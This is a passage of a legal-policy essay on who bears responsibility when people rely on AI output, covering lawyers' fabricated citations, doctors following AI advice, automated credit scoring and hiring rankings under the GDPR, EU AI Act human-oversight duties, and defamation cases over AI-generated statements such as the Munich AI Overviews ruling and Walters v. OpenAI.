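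Instructions protect a firm less if its staff have no time to follow them. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that people comply. A partner who sends a junior lawyer a memo saying to verify everything, then assigns three briefs in one day, has arguably set a policy without making reasonable efforts to ensure compliance.

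Checking AI output with a second AI system is a weak substitute for reading it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer had ChatGPT improve his briefs and ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. In one brief, 21 of 23 quotations from cases were made up. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify whatever they cite. It also declined to award the other side its legal costs, in part because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

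### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

The duty is harder for doctors to meet, because they often have no check equivalent to looking up a case. An American doctor is negligent if their care falls below what a competent doctor in the same field would provide in similar circumstances. Courts have traditionally given great weight to what doctors customarily do, unlike Hand in the tugboat case. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, approved a version of this standard that gives custom less weight and lets courts find a common practice unreasonable. Under English law, which is similar in outline, a doctor can rely on a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided it stands up to logical analysis.

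Neither approach has a special rule for AI. If a program recommends a dose that a competent doctor would recognise as dangerous, following the recommendation is negligent. If the advice was sensible on the information available, a bad result doesn't make following it negligent. Likewise, a doctor who rejects a correct suggestion for good medical reasons is not necessarily negligent. Mock jurors seem to give doctors some credit for agreeing with an AI, but agreement is only evidence of reasonable care and cannot replace it.

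Published guidance mostly calls for doctors to have reasons for following AI advice. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and should be ready to justify following the AI's advice. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. Court decisions on doctors and modern AI are scarce, so nobody knows how thorough a review judges will require.

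Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 screening scans, eight of which show cancer. It flags seven of the eight, along with 80 healthy scans. Only 7 of its 87 flags, or 8%, are correct, so a good radiologist will dismiss most of them. If one she dismissed turns out to be cancer and the patient sues, a fair jury would need to see the 80 flags she was right to dismiss as well as the one she got wrong, or at least hear what the flagged spot looked like before anyone knew it was cancer.

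Fear of liability could also make AI less useful. The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that a doctor who always gives standard care is fairly safe from liability, whatever the program recommends. The doctor therefore has a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who does this would ignore a program that correctly spots a patient who needs an unusual dose, which is when the program could help most.

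### Cost, independent evidence and time

| | Detective with a face match | Lawyer with a case citation | Doctor with a suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Some hours of ordinary police work | A few minutes per case | Anything from a second look to a biopsy, which can do harm |
| Independent evidence | Alibis, work and travel records, fingerprints | The published decision, which settles whether the case exists | Symptoms, tests and colleagues' opinions, which may conflict |
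| Time available | Often days or weeks | Until a deadline, which a court may extend | Sometimes only minutes |
| If no check is possible | Make no arrest on the match alone | Leave the case out | Decide anyway |

The lawyers should be judged most harshly if only the effort of checking is considered. But an invented citation usually does less damage than a wrongful arrest, and the other side or the judge may catch it when they look for the case. Osorio had no such protection until he was in jail. Since Hand's formula multiplies the chance of harm by its size, a detective can owe several hours of checking where a lawyer owes five minutes. There was ample time to check in Florence, where more than four months passed between the attempted fraud and the arrest.

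People in medicine have considered these trade-offs more openly than people in policing. According to Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026), designers of tests for infectious disease often accept more false alarms to avoid missing contagious patients, and medical staff then investigate each case. A face search that returns several possible suspects could be defended in the same way, since a longer list is more likely to include the culprit. That defence fails if a detective picks one name from the list and investigates no further.

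The difference in the last row of the table matters most to fairness. A lawyer can drop a citation and a detective can keep investigating, usually without losing much. But a doctor with a dying patient has to choose, and doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

### When checking is not feasible

The law already makes some allowance for emergencies. A doctor with two minutes to decide has to do what a competent doctor would do in that time, which may be to trust a well-tested program. The allowance is much smaller for people who created their own emergency.

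The law makes less allowance for inexperience. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified driver, even though she could not have met it. That protects anyone she might hit, but it means that someone can be legally negligent without deserving much moral blame. A new editor who lacks the knowledge to spot a misleading court document could be in the same position. The best protection for such people is to ask someone more experienced, which worked in *Wilsher*, and a firm has to make sure that there is someone to ask.

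Checking is often infeasible only because of how someone set up the work. If the news firm runs 200 items a day and each needs a ten-minute check, the checks take about 33 hours, which is more than four editors can do in a full working day. It would be unfair to blame a lone editor for skipping most of them, but not for skipping the check on an item that plainly accused a named person of theft. If only 20 of the 200 items make claims that could seriously hurt someone, one editor can check those in under three and a half hours. If the firm neither hires more editors nor sorts the items by risk, a court should examine that choice.

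In other cases, people could not check the output even with unlimited time. An AI system might predict from a heart trace that a patient will develop an irregular heartbeat, using patterns that no cardiologist can see. A duty to verify that prediction would be impossible to fulfil. People can instead check whether anyone has tested the system on similar patients, how often it is wrong at the hospital using it, and whether its accuracy has slipped since last year. An individual doctor can ask these questions, but only the hospital and the developer are likely to have the data to answer them.

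American regulation of medical software partly follows this logic. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In 2022 guidance, the agency reasoned that people are more likely to defer to software that gives a single answer than to software that lists options, and that urgent decisions leave too little time for review. Software that gives a single answer or supports urgent decisions would therefore generally need to meet the requirements for devices. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its position on single answers for cases where only one option is medically appropriate.

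The law leaves more of the burden with doctors who can check a product's output, but the developer has to prove more before selling a product whose output doctors can't check. Police software has no comparable federal review. A detective who cannot tell why a program picked a face has to find other evidence or leave the suspect alone. This is a fair expectation because an innocent person cannot check the match before the arrest.

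## When drawing up the shortlist counts as making the decision

A detective who relies on a face match has looked at it, but many job applicants are turned down by an AI system without any human reviewing their application. Many borrowers do reach a human, but one who nearly always follows the score. Formally, the recruiter or bank makes the decision, but courts in Europe and the United States have started to ask how much of it the company that produced the score or ranking had already made.

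### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as the recruitment vendor said its tool left the decision to the recruiter.

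Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a person's credit score was already such a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that it is if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

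The judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically. The effect on borrowers was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low.

The judges treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score, which involved no human, as the decision, so they did not need to find that anyone at the bank had been careless. Their main reason was that the woman would otherwise have had nobody to ask how the score was reached. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Two companies could then have avoided the rule by splitting the work between them.

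A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The ban applies even if nobody objects. The German court doubted that Germany's statute on scoring met the national-law exception, since it regulated how companies use scores but not how they produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

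The test depends on what happens to people with bad scores. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers, the score counts as the decision. If it refuses 60, because its staff look at payslips and often approve the loan anyway, that conclusion is much harder to defend. The judges set no threshold, but a lender that doesn't want its scores to count as decisions has to change how it treats low scorers, not just add a signature to each refusal.

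A loan officer could be right to follow nearly every score, just as the cheese factory operator was right to obey nearly every alert. If the scores are good, the bank may well have a defence to a charge of carelessness, but the decision was still made when the score was calculated. The person who was turned down needs to know how that calculation worked, whether or not the officer was right to follow the score.

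### What the company has to explain

A later case dealt with how a company must explain an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it inadequate. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the assessment. The company still told her nothing more, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so she went back to court.

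According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically allow companies to withhold trade secrets.

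An expert in the Austrian case had wanted much more. According to the CJEU judgment, the expert's list included the mathematical formula, the customer's value on each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The court's version is easier for a customer to read but harder to verify. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a clear, plausible and false explanation, she might never have known, whereas she could easily see that something was wrong when her score contradicted the refusal.

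Rankings are harder to explain than scores. An applicant who came 212th can learn which of their answers scored badly, but whether a better answer would have put them in the top 20 also depends on who else applied.

### The 480 applicants nobody saw

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software ranks them and shows the top 20 to a manager, who interviews them and hires one. The manager made 19 of the 499 rejections. The ranking and the cut-off produced the other 480, or 96%, without any human seeing the applications.

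The manager had a much larger part in choosing the person who got the job than in rejecting the 480 applicants who missed the shortlist. If all 500 started with an equal chance, reaching the shortlist made that person's chance 25 times better, raising it from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, and the manager's choice then made it a certainty. So the manager can truthfully claim to have chosen the new employee, even though no person rejected the 480.

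The ranking clearly counts as a decision under the standard in SCHUFA, because a low rank led to rejection every time. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If the employer runs the software and sets the cut-off, it has made 480 such decisions itself. If a vendor produces the ranking, it may have made decisions too, although the CJEU has so far applied this reasoning to credit scores and not to job applicants.

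Checking only the manager can also hide discrimination. Say 250 women and 250 men apply, and the software shortlists 5 women and 15 men. Over 100 such vacancies, an unbiased manager hires about 25 women and 75 men, which is 5% of the shortlisted women and 5% of the shortlisted men. An audit of the manager would find nothing wrong, even though women who applied were a third as likely as men to be hired.

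American guidelines treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of discrimination that the employer must justify. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that it is unclear whether to measure this at screening, interview or hiring. They add that employers have the legal duty but usually cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm, while the vendor often cannot see how its product performs at each employer.

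New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, requires employers to publish yearly bias audits, but only for tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an employer who believes that its recruiters really decide can conclude that it has nothing to audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers posting the required reports, but that figure doesn't show how many of the rest broke the law.

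### How a ranking limits the people who come after it

The municipality that assessed an AI recruitment tool before adopting it could have used the tool in its hiring in several ways. *Transparency as Answerability* models three of them and examines what each participant could still find out. One of the hiring manager's questions was "Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached?"

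| How the municipality uses the tool | Who assesses applicants that meet the basic requirements | Can the manager answer yes? |
|---|---|---|
| To check basic requirements only | Recruiter and manager assess all of them | Yes |
| To rank applicants for a selection meeting | The meeting, working from the AI's scores | Only partly |
| To rank them and cut off the list | People assess those above the cut, nobody those below it | No for those below the cut, partly at best for the rest |

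The selection meeting is the most interesting of these, because a human still considers everyone. Before the tool, the recruiter and the manager each scored the applicants and came to the meeting with their own opinions. With the tool, they would come with a ranking. They could accept it without effort, but to override it they would have to open an applicant's full set of scored answers. The same people would meet with the same formal authority, but they would know less about the applicants.

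The tool's design added to this. According to *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, recruiters could read the scores but not edit them, so someone who disagreed had to work around the ranking. Outsourced human assessors scored some applicants. They read the whole interview, while the software scored each answer separately. The recruiter's screen did not show which applicants a human had scored.

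These are models of possible arrangements, not observations of how recruiters behaved, and one of the researchers co-owns the firm that carried out the audit. Still, the municipality found the results useful enough to add formal checkpoints and new record-keeping to its hiring. When a tool ranks an applicant below the cutoff, that ranking is the final decision for the applicant. None of the 40 works that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* examined in detail established that an AI system can safely make final employment decisions.

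### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law has no equivalent of Article 22, so a rejected applicant who wants to sue the vendor needs another legal basis. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that its AI recommendations discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes four more plaintiffs, all over 40, who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview.

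The federal statutes mainly bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Mobley says that one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, so it is unlikely that a recruiter had read the application.

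The agent in this theory is Workday itself, not its software, and the employers remain answerable for their own hiring. The theory depends on how much judgment they handed over. An employer who uses a spreadsheet to remove applicants without a nursing licence has delegated none, because the employer chose the rule. Employers delegate a great deal when they let a vendor's model work out what a good applicant looks like. The municipality's tool falls between these cases, since the vendor and the municipality would write the questions and scoring criteria together.

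The claims rest largely on *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. This theory suits a ranking that nobody designed to discriminate. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley's attempt to hold the vendor liable. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls that position novel. Then, in April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its own enforcement, but the order does not stop private plaintiffs from relying on it.

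In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, it covers people over 40 whom employers have rejected through Workday's platform since September 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can later try to show that these people's situations differ too much for one case. That argument could be a serious obstacle if each employer configured the software differently.

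On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the plaintiffs' latest complaint. The plaintiffs then amended it to try to preserve their claims under California law and one plaintiff's claim of physical disability discrimination. HR Dive (2026) reports that the amended complaint alleges that the tools use data such as gaps in employment and medical leave. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing summed up the March ruling as "not much, carry on", though some commentators treated it as a major event.

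As of April 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had set no trial date. It had not decided whether Workday acted as the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated. The 2024 ruling means only that a vendor cannot get such a case dismissed at the start just by arguing that the employer formally made the decision.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. *How to Test for Compliance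 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present. On that reading, an employer whose staff can open only the top 20 of 500 applications would have a problem, because nobody could reverse the rejection of the other 480. Adding a button that opens any application might satisfy the wording, but it would do little for those 480 applicants if recruiters had no time or reason to press it.

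The law's reference to automation bias is welcome but weak, because neither warnings nor training reduced errors of omission among the students Skitka tested. Most mistaken rejections are errors of omission, since the system has flagged nothing about the applicant that would make a recruiter look. A law based on how many of these errors overseers catch would be harder to comply with than one based on whether they are aware of the danger.

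Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under such a rule, the detective in Florence, Kentucky, would have needed a colleague to examine the match too. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider two checks disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in cases where a mistake can put someone in jail.

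None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether a human safeguard is real, if anything does. That overstates the role of contracts when a system makes decisions about people, because Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling already apply. But Article 22 is much less specific than the AI Act about how good the human reviewer has to be.

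### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Some critics think such duties would do harm even if they applied today. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules reassure everyone without reducing the harm and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise meet more resistance. In Green's view, the rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff who have little power over it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so.

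Article 22 gives companies a reason to do what Green fears. It covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside its scope, and a reviewer who approves everything costs the least. The SCHUFA ruling reduces this incentive when one company supplies the score and another makes the formal decision. If a single company does both, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much its reviewer actually evaluates the decisions.

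Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism of human oversight but think it can work under the right conditions. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risks. Options that don't give the overseer this power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default, are "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.

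They also argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. If so, a deployer can't defend itself by blaming an overseer who lacked any of them. A recruiter who has no access to the 480 applications can't oversee the rejections effectively, and for the same reason isn't responsible for them. This answers Green's worry about scapegoats in principle, but in practice a manager may still blame the recruiter.

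The conditions are useful for finding faults in a job before anyone does it. For example, a recruiter whose task is to prevent unfairness but whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn that holding overseers to account can also backfire, because overseers who have to file a report each time they overrule the system may stop overruling it if they doubt that they could justify their decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on work design, such as making the job satisfying enough that people want to do it well.

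Sterz and colleagues propose software that picks out the applicants whom the AI has obviously treated fairly, so that the overseer can concentrate on the others. This would save a lot of time, but it is another preselection, so it should be used with care. If the software has the same blind spots as the AI, it will hide the rejections that most need human review.

Langer and colleagues ask how an inspector could tell whether oversight works. A checklist is cheap, and might cover whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias or whether there is a stop button. An employer could meet both requirements even if nobody looked at the 480. An inspector could instead give overseers real tasks and count how many bad outputs they catch. This takes money and expertise, results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test after the software or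 the staff change. For fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where the answers are unclear. For a system that rejects hundreds of people per vacancy, the test should come first, because the checklist answers will nearly always look fine. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, since a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. The strength of their reply to Green therefore depends on which tests regulators demand.

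### Evidence that a review was real

Regulators and courts have roughly described what makes a human review a sham. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone routinely apply the machine's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not shown that its staff's review was much more than symbolic before it shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud.

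The time spent on each application is the easiest thing to check. If one recruiter confirmed 480 rejections in a four-hour afternoon, each took 30 seconds on average, which is hardly enough to read an application. Longer times are weaker evidence that the recruiter read the applications, because a file can sit open while the recruiter does something else.

The number of rejections that the recruiter overturned is informative only if someone knows which ones were wrong. Suppose the software wrongly rejected 24 of the 480. A recruiter who overturns no rejections across many vacancies adds nothing. But one who overturns 24 rejections at random would rescue only about one of the wrongly rejected applicants, while the log would show a 5% override rate, which looks reasonable.

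A better test is to give two groups of recruiters the same 40 past applications, with high scores attached for one group and low scores for the other. If the first group would interview 35 applicants and the second only 6, the score mostly determines who gets an interview. If the groups would interview 22 and 18, the recruiters are mostly judging the applications. This comes close to measuring what the CJEU meant by drawing strongly on a score, and no real applicant loses a job because of the test.

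That test doesn't cover applicants whom recruiters never see. To check for good candidates among them, the employer could take 24 of the 480 at random, remove their scores and mix them in with the 20 on the shortlist. If the recruiter would interview 3 of the 24, the software has probably screened out about 60 applicants worth interviewing. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 150, so the employer would need to repeat this over many vacancies. Each time, the employer should interview the applicants the recruiter picks.

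A rejected applicant can't run any of these tests, and may not know there was a ranking. The GDPR already requires the company that controls the data to show that it follows the rules, which is fair, since the company has the records. When the AI Act's duties take effect, deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months.

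## Responsibility for publishing an AI-generated text

Anyone can read a published accusation, including the person it accuses, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that there was a ranking. The accountant's strongest claim against the news firm is for defamation, and that claim depends little on who wrote the item. In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one other person, and someone who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it.

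### Publishers and carriers

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes the traditional distinction between publishers and carriers. A publisher, such as a newspaper, decides what to print and is liable for it, while a carrier, such as a phone company, transmits whatever callers say and is not liable for their words. Bookshops fall in between. They choose their stock but can't read every page, so they are usually liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory.

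In two early internet cases, an online service's legal responsibility for content depended largely on whether it reviewed what it carried. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookshop rather than a publisher, because it carried an outside company's newsletter without reviewing it. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive material. Screening therefore left Prodigy more exposed to liability than CompuServe. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post.

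The editor in the example is plainly a publisher, because they could have left the accusation out but put it before the public. The firm is a publisher too, since it issues the news under its own name. This is true even though a program wrote the drafts and picked the four finalists, just as a newspaper is the publisher of a column it bought from someone else. The program's role matters more to the next question, whether the editor or the firm was at fault.

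### The fault an American claimant has to prove

Until 1964, an American newspaper could owe damages for a false statement even if it had been careful. That year, the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that public officials must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court soon extended the rule to other public figures. In 1974 it held that private people must also prove some fault, and most states require them to prove negligence.

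The accountant is a private person, so carelessness by the editor or the firm, such as skipping the ten-minute check, would normally be enough.

If the draft had accused a senator instead, failing to check it would not be enough to prove actual malice, because the Supreme Court requires evidence that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth. An editor who approves a draft unread has no doubts about a sentence they never saw, so reading less can make actual malice harder to prove.

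Knowing the system's error rate could change that. If 2% of drafts are false, an editor who knows the figure probably doesn't seriously doubt any particular draft. But when the worst scorer ranks 64 drafts, the top one is false 72.6% of the time, and an editor who knew this and published that draft unread would look reckless.

The engineers' knowledge might not count against the editor. In *Sullivan*, the *Times* had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking its own files. The Court held that the files did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for the publication had to know about the errors themselves. A firm might therefore be safer from a senator's lawsuit if it never tells its editors how badly the scorer performs, but the accountant could use that silence as evidence of negligence.

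English law gives editors a better reason to read AI-generated text before publishing it. A publisher can defend a false statement on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. It is hard to see how anyone could have believed that about a text nobody had read.

### The Munich ruling on statements nobody selected

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, have no editor. Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by five trillion searches a year and gets 16,000 mistaken summaries a second. The true number must be lower because not every search produces a summary, but no staff of editors could read all the summaries. If only a person who picks each statement could be a publisher, text chosen automatically would have no publisher.

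Munich Regional Court I (2026) refused to accept that result in a judgment dated May 28, 2026. A publishing house and its subsidiary had brought the claim over a search summary. In January, Google's search box suggested a search for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam". The search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and said that they lured customers into subscriptions. The first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

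German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm done by the pages it lists. It has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that its summaries deserved the same treatment, but the court held that they were Google's own statements, for three main reasons:

- The summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, using a system that Google had introduced and whose algorithms only Google could influence.
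- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- If the summary did not count as Google's statement, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy. They couldn't sue the linked websites over claims that those websites had never made.

The second reason is the strongest because a system that invents an accusation isn't passing on anyone else's speech. The first reason is broader because it also seems to cover a summary that faithfully paraphrases someone else's false article. Liability for such a summary would be harsh by the standards applied to search engines but normal by those applied to newspapers, which can't escape liability by rewording another paper's libel.

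The court also said that the reasons for the search-engine rule did not apply to the summaries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines because people could not find their way around the internet without them, and because a search company can't investigate every page it lists. But links alone already make the internet usable, and Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

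Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that a speaker is normally still liable for a statement that readers could disprove with more research. It relied on cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper. In those cases, a publisher is liable for a complete claim in a headline even if the article inside corrects it. The summary was complete in itself, and the court found no warning in it that the content might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

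For the same reason, a news firm could not avoid responsibility by printing "readers should verify this item" beneath the accusation. The accountant's clients would read the accusation, and few would look for the court file.

In LG München I (2026), the court ordered Google to stop making the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award damages. According to the official German text, such an order does not require fault. The court left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. The publishers had complained on February 2, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later.

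The publishers did not win everything, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They failed to disprove an alleged link to a debt collector, and another statement they objected to did not appear in the summaries. The article also reports that the court classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even harsh opinions, but the court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight, partly because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. Having a person choose the text can therefore increase legal protection as well as liability. If an editor had read the same sentence, agreed with it and published it, it would have been a person's opinion, though the editor might still have lost because it rested on false facts.

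Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal, and no decision on an appeal had been reported by early December. The issue may reach Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, through another case. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that an appeals court in Hamm imposed a similar duty under unfair-competition law on May 12 and allowed an appeal to that court. A Hamburg court had already applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabricated statement in September 2025. That month, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

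### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

A year before the Munich ruling, ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, won the first major American case, brought by the radio host Mark Walters. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT returned a message that it could not open the link. After Riehl tried again several times, it produced a summary that described Walters as accused of embezzling from the group. The real lawsuit did not involve embezzlement. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and according to the ABA Journal he never published it.

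Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three separate grounds on which the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and what he already knew about the lawsuit. Second, Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he had to prove as a public figure. Third, Walters admitted the output had not harmed him.

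Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product that it knew would invent things. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took. She is right that knowing a product sometimes errs does not prove carelessness, since a newspaper also knows that it will print some mistakes. But her answer leaves open how much care is enough. Walters offered no evidence on that, while OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

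The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

| | Munich | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | An order to stop | Damages |
| Fault required | None | Negligence, or actual malice for a public figure |
| Who saw the statement | Potentially anyone who ran the search | One journalist, who found that it was false |
| Warnings | None in the summary, according to the court | Several, which the journalist had seen |
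| Request for a correction before suing | Yes | No |

The larger difference is in the reader each court had in mind. The Georgia court asked what Riehl, who sat on the group's board and had a copy of the complaint, would have believed, while the Munich court asked what an ordinary person would understand from a quick look. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the Georgia court's assumption to become harder to defend as people come to trust AI more. Even physicians have believed a wrong answer because it came with a source.

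Riehl chose not to use the output. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for what it writes. That description fits the news firm's system fairly well, because an editor is supposed to read the drafts first, but it doesn't fit a summary that goes straight to the public. If Riehl had printed the claim, Walters would have had a much stronger case against the newspaper than against OpenAI. AEI (2025) considers that difference sound policy, since it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. But warning users is far cheaper than reducing errors, so a rule that gave full credit for a warning would give developers little reason to do more.

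### Newer American cases and platform immunity

The activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google could test these issues further. He sued in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that Google's chatbot Bard had invented sexual assault accusations against him, among other things. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She called the issues "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary principles.

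Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's theory that Google acted with actual malice by deliberately building a bias against him into its model. Starbuck's evidence includes the chatbot's statements. The judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The theory seems weak, because a chatbot that can make up a crime can also make up statements about its maker's intentions. A claimant would do better to show that the company kept producing a particular falsehood after someone had reported it, since the company then knew about it.

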